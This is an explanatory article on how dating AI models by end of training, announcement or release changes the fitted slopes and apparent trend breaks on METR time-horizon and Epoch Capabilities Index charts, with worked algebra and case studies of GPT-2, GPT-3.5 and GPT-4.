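# Dating AI models on capability charts by announcement, release or end of training

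## The dates a model has and the ones that charts use

A typical chart of AI progress plots each model's test score against a date. A model here means a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude. Researchers fit a line through the points, use its slope to measure the pace of progress, and report an acceleration when the newer points rise more steeply than the older ones.

An AI model has several dates that a capability chart could use. The company that builds it (a "lab") finishes training on one day, and may let its own staff use the model, announce it and release it to the public on other days. The gaps between these dates range from nothing to many months, differ between labs and change over the years. Some models are never released to the public. A chart needs one date per model, and the choice can make the fitted trend steeper or flatter. The rule for choosing is called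 the dataset's dating convention.

### From the end of pretraining to later snapshots

A lab first pretrains a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. The lab knows to the hour when pretraining ended, but outsiders learn the day only if the lab publishes it in a technical report, an employee mentions it, or someone leaks it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, keeps a database of more than 3,700 models with columns for hardware, batch size and power draw, but none for the day training ended. Its column for how long training took is filled in for 15% of the models. An analyst who wanted to plot every model by the end of its training would have to search for most of the dates one by one.

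Post-training comes next. The lab shows the base model examples of good answers and rewards it for solving problems, until it behaves like a product. A lab can build several products on one base model, so several points on a chart may share a single pretraining run. The training completion date is therefore the end of pretraining for a base model and the end of post-training for a finished product.

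The end of post-training is harder to date, even inside the lab, because engineers save many intermediate versions (checkpoints) and may keep adjusting the model until shortly before launch. Outsiders can sometimes get a clue from the identifier that programmers use to call a model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has the identifier claude-opus-4-20250514, and Epoch AI dates its publication to 22 May 2025, eight days after the date in the identifier. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the difference is five days. Presumably the identifier marks the day Anthropic froze that version. This is weak evidence, though, because the identifier of Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains the publication date.

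The internal availability date is the day the lab's staff could first use the model. It can fall before post-training ends if staff try out checkpoints. People outside the lab depend on the lab to disclose it later.

The announcement date is the day the lab first publicly announces the model or its results, whether or not anyone outside the lab can use it. This is the easiest date to establish because the blog post or livestream is dated. The lab may be announcing a finished product, a preview of one, or just a set of test results.

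Some outsiders, usually safety testers or selected customers, get limited access to a model before its release. The public tends to learn of this from the testers' own reports. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, got access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model. A score from such a test may therefore belong to a slightly different model from the one the public receives. Other developers give no early access. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR marks its evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as done without company involvement.

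The release date is the day the general public could first use the model or download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). The time from the end of training to release is the release lag. The release date can be ambiguous, even though release is a public event. For example, OpenAI opened the full version of o1 to ChatGPT subscribers on 5 December 2024 and to programmers twelve days later.

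After release, labs often replace a model with a newer version and keep the name. The lab publishes a date for each frozen version, called a snapshot. Epoch AI lists three versions of GPT-4o from 2024, dated May, August and November, with nearly identical scores. But the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.3 points higher than the June version on Epoch's index of capabilities, at a time when the best models of that type were gaining about 6 points a year. Pairing the October score with the June date would credit Anthropic with more than eight months of progress it had not yet made.

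### Time horizon, the ECI and log-perplexity

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The quickest took about a second and the longest around 30 hours. Then they had each AI model attempt the tasks, about eight times each, and fitted a curve for its chance of success:

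$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Charts of time horizon use a logarithmic vertical axis, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025.

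The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. METR also warns that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. Estimates below that can change too. When METR enlarged and revised its set of tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). At the 131-day doubling time METR then found for models since 2023, that revision equals nearly three months of progress. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a later correction of a modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of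 early models by less. Dates are therefore one of several sources of error, and some of the others are just as large.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Single benchmarks wear out within a few years, because models start to get nearly everything right. The ECI gets around this by comparing models through the tests they have in common, as examiners can compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

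$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the ECI score of model $m$, which represents its capability. $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply that benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all three together, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A single score means little by itself, and Epoch AI advises readers to look at differences between models and at changes of slope. It adds that when the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The ECI and the time horizon are not fully independent, since METR's time horizons are among the 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists.

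Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, applies to base models. It measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The model reads $N$ fragments of text in order and gives a probability to each one before seeing it. The more probability it puts on what actually comes next, the lower, and better, $L$ is. A value of 2 (with natural logarithms) means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among $e^2$, or about 7.4, fragments. Values are comparable only if the models read the same text, cut into fragments in the same way. A lab can compute $L$ as soon as pretraining ends, without a product or users, so the natural date to use is when training was completed. OpenAI's loss curve, with its apparent break in February 2026, uses this measure.

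None of the three formulas contains a date. Epoch stresses this about the ECI, whose only input is benchmark performance. A wrong date therefore moves a model's point sideways on the chart without changing its height.

### The dating conventions of METR and Epoch

METR plots time horizons against public release dates. In its founding paper, however, Kwa and colleagues define "release date" as the day the lab first publicly announced the model. The two dates are the same or nearly the same for most models, so the difference rarely matters. It would matter a good deal for o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025.

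METR plots GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 at their original release dates but uses scores from other models. OpenAI had withdrawn the originals by the time METR wanted to test them, so Kwa and colleagues ran the closest models still available, which OpenAI advertised as equally good. This is reasonable if the substitutes were no better than the originals.

The date when METR tests a model does not affect where the model's point goes on the chart. METR publishes a horizon once the model is public and the estimate is solid. For example, it added Gemini 3 Pro to its page on 3 February 2026, eleven weeks after the model's release. METR also skips some releases, so the right-hand edge of its chart can lack important models for months.

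In its model database, Epoch AI defines "publication date" as a model's publication, announcement or release date, but does not specify which takes precedence. If Epoch knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July, which can be wrong by six months. The database also has a category for models that the public cannot use, and these have publication dates too.

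Epoch AI dates each version of a model separately for the ECI. Its ECI frontier data dates o1 to 17 December 2024, the date in that snapshot's identifier, although the name had been in use since OpenAI released o1-preview in September. It dates one GPT-4o version to 6 August 2024, nearly three months after the first. Dating by version is sound because it ties each score to the version tested, but the date may be later than the first appearance of the model's name.

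Epoch does not apply the rule evenly. Claude Opus 4 sits at its release date, while Claude 3 Opus sits at 29 February 2024, the date in its identifier, four days before Anthropic announced it. A version labelled "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" has a release date of 25 January 2024. And the "release dates" in the frontier data do not always match the "publication dates" that Epoch AI gives alongside its benchmark scores:

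| Model | Release date in the frontier data | Publication date in the benchmark data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 22 November 2023 | 2 November 2023 | 20 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 13 December 2023 | 15 February 2024 | 64 days |
| Falcon-40B | 25 May 2023 | 15 March 2023 | 71 days |
| Grok-3 mini | 24 June 2025 | 9 April 2025 | 76 days |

Falcon-40B's earlier date could be the date of an announcement, or Epoch may have known only the month, in which case it enters the 15th. These cases do little damage, because Epoch fits its trend only to models that were the best of their time, and none of the four was.

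The order of release dates also determines which models Epoch AI includes in its trend lines, because it fits them through the models that were best on release. The frontier is the best score that any model has reached by a given day, and a public frontier counts only released models. Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 and held the top score for 23 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro. If Google DeepMind had released it 24 days later, it would never have been on the frontier, and the trend line would have been fitted to one fewer point.

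### What labs could build, what the public knew, what people could use

People use these charts to answer at least three kinds of question, and each calls for a different date. Someone studying the pace of research needs training completion dates, which show what labs could build by a given day. A historian of policy or markets may need announcement dates, which show what the public knew. Someone studying AI's effects on work, or its misuse by criminals, needs release dates, which show what people could use.

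On 1 March 2025, the best model anyone could use, by Epoch's scores, was o1 at 142.7. OpenAI had shown results for o3 in December, so the public already knew of a better model, and some version of it had existed inside OpenAI since at least then. When o3 came out in April, Epoch scored it at 147.1, more than 4 points above o1. By Epoch's rule of thumb, that gap is nearly a doubling of the time horizon. Only the labs' staff knew what other models they had running on 1 March.

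No single date would have worked for all three questions. A chart that uses release dates leaves o3 out of the March picture, although it was already well known. A chart that uses announcement dates includes o3, which is wrong if the chart is meant to show what people could use. The training completion date would suit the research question best, but outsiders usually don't know it. Models that a lab never releases have a training completion date and perhaps an announcement date, but no release date, so they never appear on any public frontier.

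METR and Epoch have good practical reasons to prefer release dates, since anyone can check them and nearly every model of interest has one. But readers mostly want to learn from these charts how fast the technology is advancing, which is a question about what labs could build. A release-dated chart shows that only to the extent that release lags stay about the same from one model to the next.

### Trend breaks

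A trend break is a point when the slope of a fitted trend changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places one in April 2024 for the ECI and a similar one in October 2024 for METR's time horizons.

Whether a break in the trend is real matters most for forecasts, because small differences in slope compound. METR has used a horizon of 167 working hours, about a month of human work, as a milestone. Reaching it from a horizon of two hours takes a little over six doublings. That is almost three and a half years at the 196-day doubling time METR finds for the whole period since 2019, but about a year and a half at the 89-day doubling time it finds for models since 2024. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an essay on the same data, reports that four curves fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts.

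Safety policy also relies on these measurements. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to what their models can do. A lab that expects to reach a capability threshold in three years will prepare differently from one that expects to reach it in 18 months.

The break Epoch found also coincides roughly with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They are a natural explanation for the acceleration, but that explanation depends on the timing being right. If labs had only begun to release their models sooner after training, the points on a release-dated chart would be closer together and the line would steepen for a while, even if the labs were learning to build better models no faster than before.

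## How a dating error changes a fitted trend

Simple algebra gives the size of that effect. Suppose labs improve at a perfectly steady pace, so that a model whose training ends at time $t$ has capability

$$C = a + b\,t$$

where $a$ is the starting level and $b$ is the gain per year. A release-dated chart puts the model at

$$d = t + L$$

where $L$ is the release lag. Any bend in the chart must then come from $L$, because nothing else changes pace. The examples below set $b$ at 14 ECI points a year, the rate that Epoch AI finds for record-setting models since September 2024.

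### Constant, drifting, shortened and random lags

If the lag $L$ is the same for every model, substituting $t = d - L$ gives $C = (a - bL) + b\,d$. The slope is still $b$, but with a lag of six months the whole line sits 7 points lower than it would on a chart of training dates. An estimate of how good the labs' models are today should therefore add the 7 points, while an estimate of the pace of progress needs no correction.

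Now let the lag drift by $g$ years for each year of training, so that $L = L_0 + g\,t$. Then $d = L_0 + (1+g)\,t$, and the slope on the chart becomes

$$\frac{b}{1+g}$$

Suppose the lag falls from eight months to two over two years of training. Then $g = -0.25$, and the chart shows 18.7 points a year, a third more than the true 14, because two years of progress is released in 18 months. If the lag instead grows at the same rate, the chart shows 11.2 points a year. The lag may also depend on capability. If labs spent an extra week testing a model for every ECI point it gained, $g$ would be about 0.27 and the slope would drop to 11 points a year.

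Shrinking lags can't inflate a slope for long, because a lag can't fall below zero. At the rate in the first example, an eight-month lag reaches zero after two years and eight months. To double the slope for two years, labs would have to release four years of progress in that time, which they could do only if their models had been waiting at least two years for release when the speed-up began.

A lab might instead cut its lag once and keep it there. Say two models finish training six months apart, and the first waits six months for release while the second waits two. They come out two months apart. The chart shows 7 points of progress in two months, or 42 points a year, which is triple the true pace. If later models also wait two months, the slope goes back to 14, but the new points lie 4.7 points above the extension of the old line and stay there. The apparent pace since the last slow release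 falls back towards the truth as the months pass:

| Time between the ends of training | Time between releases | Apparent pace, points a year | Multiple of the true pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 42 | 3 |
| 12 months | 8 months | 21 | 1.5 |
| 24 months | 20 months | 16.8 | 1.2 |
| 36 months | 32 months | 15.8 | 1.1 |

Lags that vary at random, with no trend, do something less obvious: they flatten the line. The slope of an ordinary least-squares fit is the covariance of score and date divided by the variance of the dates. If the lag is unrelated to the training date, that works out as

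$$\frac{\text{Cov}(C,d)}{\text{Var}(d)} = b\,\frac{\text{Var}(t)}{\text{Var}(t)+\text{Var}(L)}$$

A lag with a standard deviation of three months, roughly what you get if lags are spread evenly between zero and ten months, has a variance of 9. Training dates spread evenly over a 24-month window have a variance of $24^2/12 = 48$. The fitted slope is then on average 48/(48 + 9), or 0.84, times the true slope, so for a true pace of 14 points a year the fit gives 11.8. The factor falls to 0.57 over a 12-month window and to 0.25 over a six-month window, where the fit gives 3.5 for the same true pace.

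A model with a late release date may have finished training long before. Its score then belongs further left on the chart, so plotting it by release date pulls the right end of the fitted line down. Models released unusually soon after training pull the left end up.

Statisticians call this the errors-in-variables problem. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* calls the same ratio the "attenuation factor", in the context of medical studies where researchers measure patients' exposure imprecisely. Errors in the scores make the slope less certain but don't bias it.

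Some dating errors don't bias a fitted trend. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a radon study that assigned people with missing measurements the average for their area. The true values then scatter around the recorded one. This is called Berkson error, and it leaves the slope of a simple linear fit unbiased. Epoch introduces roughly this kind of error when it knows only the month and enters the 15th. Release lags are different because the recorded date scatters around the true one.

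The flattening is worst over short periods, and the most recent part of a chart usually covers a short period. If the true pace doubled to 28 points a year, a line fitted only to the last six months of models would show an average of just 7 points a year, given the same three-month spread. Random lags are therefore more likely to hide a recent acceleration than to create one, though a line fitted to a few points can be far off in either direction. Lags that change systematically are more likely to create a false acceleration. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* explains that, in general, errors that depend on the true value or on the outcome can bias a result in either direction.

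### Months ahead of trend

Disputes about a single surprising model are easier to follow in units of time. A model's months ahead of trend are its height above the trend line divided by the slope:

$$m = 12 \times \frac{C - \hat{C}(d)}{\hat{b}}$$

Here $\hat{C}(d)$ is the line's value on the model's date and $\hat{b}$ is the fitted slope in points per year. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on the ECI when it came out on 23 April 2026. Epoch's line was at 160.1 that day, so the model was about six weeks ahead. On a chart of time horizons, a model's lead is the number of doublings above the line times the doubling time, so a model with twice the expected horizon is one doubling time ahead.

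Uncertainty in a model's score also makes it uncertain how many months the model is ahead of or behind the trend line. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, which puts the model anywhere from one month behind the line to four months ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a version of the index for hacking skills and puts GPT-5.5 3 months ahead (90% interval 1 to 5) and Claude Mythos Preview 7 months ahead (3 to 13). The number of months also depends on the slope of the line. Five points are about four months of progress at 14 points a year, but ten months at 6 points a year. The analyst should fit the line without the model in question, because including it would pull the line towards that model.

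A model that is $m$ months ahead would land on the line if its date were $m$ months later. Switching from release dates to training dates moves it the other way, to an earlier date, and so makes it look even more surprising if nothing else moves. But every other model moves too, and the line moves with them. Write $\bar{L}$ for the typical lag of the models that define the line, $L_m$ for the surprising model's own lag, and $s$ for its lead when all models sit at their training dates. Then

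$$m = s + (\bar{L} - L_m)$$

The part of the lead that comes from dating is the difference between the two lags, $\bar{L} - L_m$. Since $L_m$ can't be negative, it can't exceed $\bar{L}$. If labs typically take four months to release a model, then a model seven months ahead on the chart has a real lead of at least three months.

Mixing conventions has the same effect. Plotting one model at its announcement date and the rest at their release dates makes that model's $L_m$ smaller, by about four months for o3.

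### How a two-segment fit finds a break

A trend break concerns many models at once. The usual way to look for one is to fit two straight lines that meet at a point:

$$C = a + b_1 d + \Delta \cdot \max(0,\; d - \tau)$$

The slope is $b_1$ before the break date $\tau$ and $b_1 + \Delta$ after it. To find its April 2024 break, Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a record between December 2021 and December 2025 and tried 5,000 values of $\tau$, leaving out roughly the first and last tenth of the dates. It found the best-fitting pair of lines for each value and kept the $\tau$ with the smallest sum of squared errors.

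A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard scores that penalize extra parameters. Lower is better on both. AIC adds 2 for each parameter, and BIC adds about 2.8 when there are 17 points. The bent line has four parameters and the straight line two, but the bent line still scored better, with 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC.

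Epoch also resampled its models and repeated the fit many times. The 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, a span of 17 months. This interval does not account for dating error, because each model keeps the same date in every resample.

In a fitted trend with two slopes, a constant lag between the end of training and release doesn't change either slope, but it makes the break appear late. If labs had been taking six months to release their models, a break in April 2024 would reflect models that finished training around October 2023, so anyone looking for the cause would need to look at late 2023.

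A one-time cut in the lag between the end of training and release can put a break in the fitted trend even when progress is steady. Suppose seven models finish training at six-month intervals, each scoring exactly 7 points higher than the one before. The first five are released six months after training ends and the last two after two months, so the releases fall in months 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 32 and 38. Epoch's type of fit then gives a slope of 14 points a year before the break and 19.4 after it. The bent line has slightly better AIC and BIC values than a straight line. The break falls in month 26 or 27, more than five months before the first release with the shorter lag. With two more models at a two-month lag, the straight line is again better on both measures. Scores on real charts also scatter around the trend, which would make a bend this slight harder to detect, but the example is a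 good reason to distrust a break that depends on the last two or three points.

Random lags spread out a real break in a trend, which makes it harder to tell from a straight line. According to the nutritional toolkit, random error in the horizontal variable makes a curved relationship look straighter. A break near the edge of the data is probably the hardest to recover. *Estimation in the Cox Survival Regression Model with Covariate Measurement Error* (2018) simulates survival data with a threshold, and its estimates were better when the threshold lay near the middle. Two common corrections for measurement error generally did poorly, even when the error was modest. Survival data are very different from AI benchmark data, but the breaks people argue about on AI charts tend to be recent, and so close to the right-hand edge.

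Geologists who study past sea levels have a very similar problem, since they can date old sediments only approximately. *Modeling sea-level change using errors-in-variables integrated Gaussian processes* (2013) criticises studies that chose their break by eye and then fitted each segment to the midpoints of the date ranges, without formally accounting for the uncertainty. An errors-in-variables change-point model instead treats the true dates as unknowns and estimates them along with the slopes and the break. *Statistical modeling of rates and trends in Holocene relative sea level* (2018) describes change-point models whose segments must meet, as Epoch's do. The R package *reslr* (2023) includes a version that allows for dating errors.

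These tools would need changes before anyone used them on AI models. A sediment may be older or younger than its estimated age, but a model can't be released before it exists. Models from one lab also tend to share a release process, so their lags are not independent.

Progress may also have sped up gradually rather than at a single point. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its one-breakpoint method is a simplification and that real accelerations might be more continuous. If so, a two-segment fit will still return a breakpoint date, and a modest change in the models' dates could shift that breakpoint a lot.

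### Models that drop off the chart

A model's date can also determine whether it is included in the fit at all. A chart of record-holders, such as Epoch's, leaves out any model released after a higher-scoring one. It leaves out Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026 with a score of 154.98, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro eight weeks earlier with a score of 155.07. The difference of 0.09 points is much smaller than the uncertainty in Opus 4.6's score, which has a 90% interval from 153.3 to 156.6. If Anthropic had released the same model on 10 December 2025, it would have held the record for one day and been included in the fit.

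The larger a model's lead, the longer a lab can delay its release and still set a record. When the frontier is rising by 14 points a year, a model that beats the current record by 2 points can go unreleased for about seven weeks before rivals catch up. If it is released later than that, it won't appear on a chart of record-holders. Models with long lags are therefore the most likely to be missing, and the models on the chart have shorter lags than models in general.

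That would not change the slope if the selection stayed equally strict, but it has become stricter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. In Epoch's September 2026 data, the four records before Claude Fable 5's lasted between 28 and 56 days. A strong model could be months late in 2023 and still set a record, but by 2026 a delay of a few weeks could be enough to prevent that. So the average lag of the plotted models may have fallen even if no lab sped up its releases, which would steepen the line. The effect is probably small. If selection cut the average lag from six months to four over two years of training, it would raise the slope by 9%.

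Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeats its analysis on four versions of its data. One uses record-holders, and another uses the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. A third carries the best score forward day by day, and the last draws a straight line between successive records, so that a burst of releases does not automatically look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four. This is decent evidence that the choice of models did not create the acceleration Epoch found, but it can't rule out a dating effect, because all four versions start from the same release dates.

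Unreleased models are a harder problem because labs don't withhold models at random, which would leave the fitted line unchanged on average. They tend to hold back their newest models, which they are still testing, and sometimes models they consider too dangerous or too expensive to offer. The missing points therefore cluster at the top right of the chart, where a recent acceleration would first appear. Globaia, summarising METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, says METR's estimate of progress was higher than Anthropic's own mainly because METR included newer unreleased models.

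A data set can include unreleased models at its early end and omit them at its late end. Three of the 17 record-holders behind Epoch's April 2024 break were never released: DeepMind's Gopher, Google's GLaM, and Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia. Epoch plots them at dates in the winter of 2021–22, when their developers published results. Models that labs had but were not releasing in late 2025 are not on the chart. Epoch says that leaving out everything before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions, so these three points probably have little effect on the break.

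### A refitting test

Anyone who reports a break could check how much it owes to dating, in four steps:

1. Fit the trend separately by release date, by announcement date and, as far as possible, by training completion date. Each time, move every model on the chart. Moving only the surprising one changes its lag relative to the others, which can create or remove a lead by itself.
2. Where a date is unknown, draw the lag at random from a stated range, such as zero to ten months. Give each lab its own average, and in some runs let the averages drift over time. Independent draws for each model would test only for random scatter, which is the least likely source of a false acceleration.
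3. Work out the record-holders again after each draw, because new dates change the order, and then fit both the straight line and the bent one.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. Report how often the bent line wins with a steeper second segment, and how widely the break date varies.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, does something similar for the vertical axis. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler instead carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final trend. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, even though a systematic error in the task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler kept the release dates fixed.

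The test is biased because it adds scatter to the dates. Release dates already contain the scatter of the real lags, and subtracting a randomly drawn lag adds more. With a three-month spread in both, the flattening factor over a 24-month window falls from 0.84 to 0.73. A real break can therefore fail the test, and a break that still appears in most of the draws is more convincing. Keeping the known dates fixed reduces the problem, and an errors-in-variables model of the kind geologists use would handle it better.

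A quick calculation can show whether the full exercise is worth the trouble. Suppose the slope after the break is $r$ times the slope before it, and the faster stretch has lasted $D$ years on the chart. To produce that stretch from steady progress, labs must have shortened their lags by

$$D\,(r - 1)$$

years in total. A slope that is 20% steeper for one year needs a cut of about ten weeks, which an ordinary change in release practice could supply. A slope that is 80% steeper for two years needs a cut of 19 months, and the models released just before the break must then have waited at least that long.

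## GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where long trends begin

METR's long trend starts with four OpenAI models: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They are obsolete, but their scores still help determine the trend's doubling time of 196 days. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it kept the old scores of the first three, partly because rerunning them would have meant rebuilding the software that lets a model use tools. Each of the four except GPT-3 has two plausible dates, seven to nine months apart.

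### GPT-2's staged release

METR plots GPT-2 at 14 February 2019, the day OpenAI announced it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and reported its test results, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version that day. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

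OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages in 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). OpenAI wanted time between stages to look for misuse of the smaller models before it released a larger one. Selected partners got limited access to the two largest versions from May. The last stage came on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019), 264 days after the announcement.

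By then the delay had become less useful. In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November, it acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since the summer, but said it was finishing the staged release to give the field a complete test case.

OpenAI announced and released the smallest GPT-2 on the same day, so that version has the same date by either measure. The full model already existed in February, with published scores, so METR's February date is the better guide to what labs could build. Even that date is a little late, because training had already ended, though OpenAI did not give the end date in its announcement.

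### GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT

METR dates GPT-3.5 to 15 March 2022. Kwa and colleagues identify it with code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, two models that OpenAI offered to programmers and that few other people noticed. The name came later. When ChatGPT appeared, AIwire (2022) described GPT-3.5 as an update that OpenAI had not previously announced.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight and a half months after METR's date of 15 March. OpenAI says it fine-tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. If that model was ready by 15 March, its release lag was at most two and a half months.

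Dating GPT-3.5 to the ChatGPT launch would be a mistake for METR's purposes, because METR's score is meant to represent the models of March 2022, and ChatGPT was a later product with its own post-training. A chart of what ordinary people could use might reasonably use the launch date.

### GPT-4's seven months

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, a document about the model's risks and how the company tested for them. According to the card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. When ChatGPT's first users were trying out GPT-3.5, GPT-4's pretraining had been over for more than three months.

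OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August to test the model for dangerous behaviour, and engaged more than 50 in total. It says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launch, partly because it feared that a hasty release would push other labs to race. It hired forecasters to estimate how the timing of the launch would affect that race, and they predicted that waiting another six months would slow it down. OpenAI did not delay the launch by those six months. It ran internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release.

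The model also changed during those months. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests and, using ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, to make up fewer facts. The public couldn't use ChatGPT before 30 November 2022, so GPT-4's post-training must have run into December at least. The "August" in the system card is therefore the end of pretraining, and training of the finished product ended between December 2022 and 10 March 2023.

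On multiple-choice exams, OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model and the post-trained one did equally well on average, which suggests that the model already had most of its knowledge by August. Longer practical tasks may be different. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested early versions for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources without help. It never had access to the final version, which OpenAI says could take in longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. METR's tasks are closer to those tests than to an exam, so pairing the launch version's time horizon with the August date probably credits OpenAI with some progress it had not yet made.

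### One pair of models, four doubling times

*AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that tabulates METR's original results, lists time horizons of 36.3 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4. That is a factor of 8.9, or 3.16 doublings. Dividing the number of days between the two models by 3.16 gives the doubling time. METR later lowered its estimate of GPT-4's horizon to 3.5 minutes, which leaves 2.53 doublings.

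| Dates used | Days between the models | Doubling time, original score | Doubling time, revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's dates: 15 March 2022 and 14 March 2023 | 364 | 115 days | 144 days |
| ChatGPT launch and GPT-4 release: 30 November 2022 and 14 March 2023 | 104 | 33 days | 41 days |
| End of GPT-3.5's training and of GPT-4's pretraining: early 2022 and August 2022 | about 190 (139 to 242) | 60 days (44 to 77) | 75 days (55 to 96) |
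| End of training for both finished models: early 2022 and December 2022 to 10 March 2023 | 261 to 433 | 83 to 137 days | 103 to 171 days |

The ranges come from OpenAI's vague dates. "Early 2022" here means any day from 1 January to 15 March.

The 33-day figure reflects what the public saw, which was a chatbot in November and a far better model three and a half months later. It is almost useless as a measure of the pace of research, because it compares the date an old model belatedly reached a wide audience with the date a new one was first released.

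The pretraining dates make the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 look about twice as fast as METR's release dates do, because OpenAI's release lag grew from two and a half months or less for GPT-3.5 to seven months for GPT-4. When lags grow, dating models by release makes progress look slower. But the score is for the launch version, and dating that version by the end of its post-training gives a range that includes METR's 115 days, so METR's release dates are fairly reliable for this pair.

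These figures are not very reliable measures of progress, because each is based on only two models. METR's original confidence interval for GPT-4's horizon was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. Even if the dates and GPT-3.5's score are held fixed, the doubling time could be anywhere from 89 to 178 days within that interval.

### Nine months in a six-year line and in a one-year line

Seventeen models in METR's original data, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, had the longest time horizon of any model when they came out. A least-squares fit to these models, using METR's dates, gives a doubling time of 196 days, which matches METR's published figure. Dating GPT-2 by the release of its full weights instead of its announcement shortens the doubling time by 6%, to 184 days, which is well inside METR's confidence interval of 162 to 223 days.

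GPT-2 is the point with the most influence on the line, because it sits furthest from the average date. If a model near the line moves by $\delta$ days, the slope changes by a fraction of roughly

$$-\frac{\delta\,(d_1-\bar d)}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

where $d_1$ is the model's date, $\bar d$ is the average date and the sum runs over all the models. The approximation works for shifts that are small compared with the length of the chart. When $n$ models are spread evenly over a period $T$, moving the first one changes the slope by a fraction of about $6\delta/(nT)$. A longer period and more models both dilute the error.

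GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have less influence on the trend line because they are nearer its middle. Moving GPT-3.5's date to the ChatGPT launch changes the doubling time of the whole line from 196 to 194 days. For a line through only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same change cuts the doubling time from 115 days to 33.

A line fitted to a year of models is less sensitive to a single date than a line through only two models, but one date can still change it considerably. Eight of the seventeen record-holders came out between 5 December 2024 and 24 November 2025, starting with OpenAI's o1, and the line through them has a doubling time of 146 days. Moving o1's date nine months earlier would lengthen that to 249 days. The same shift for GPT-2 would lengthen the long trend's doubling time only from 196 to 210 days. Plotting o1's score at the release of o1-preview, just 84 days earlier, would lengthen the one-year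 line's doubling time to 173 days.

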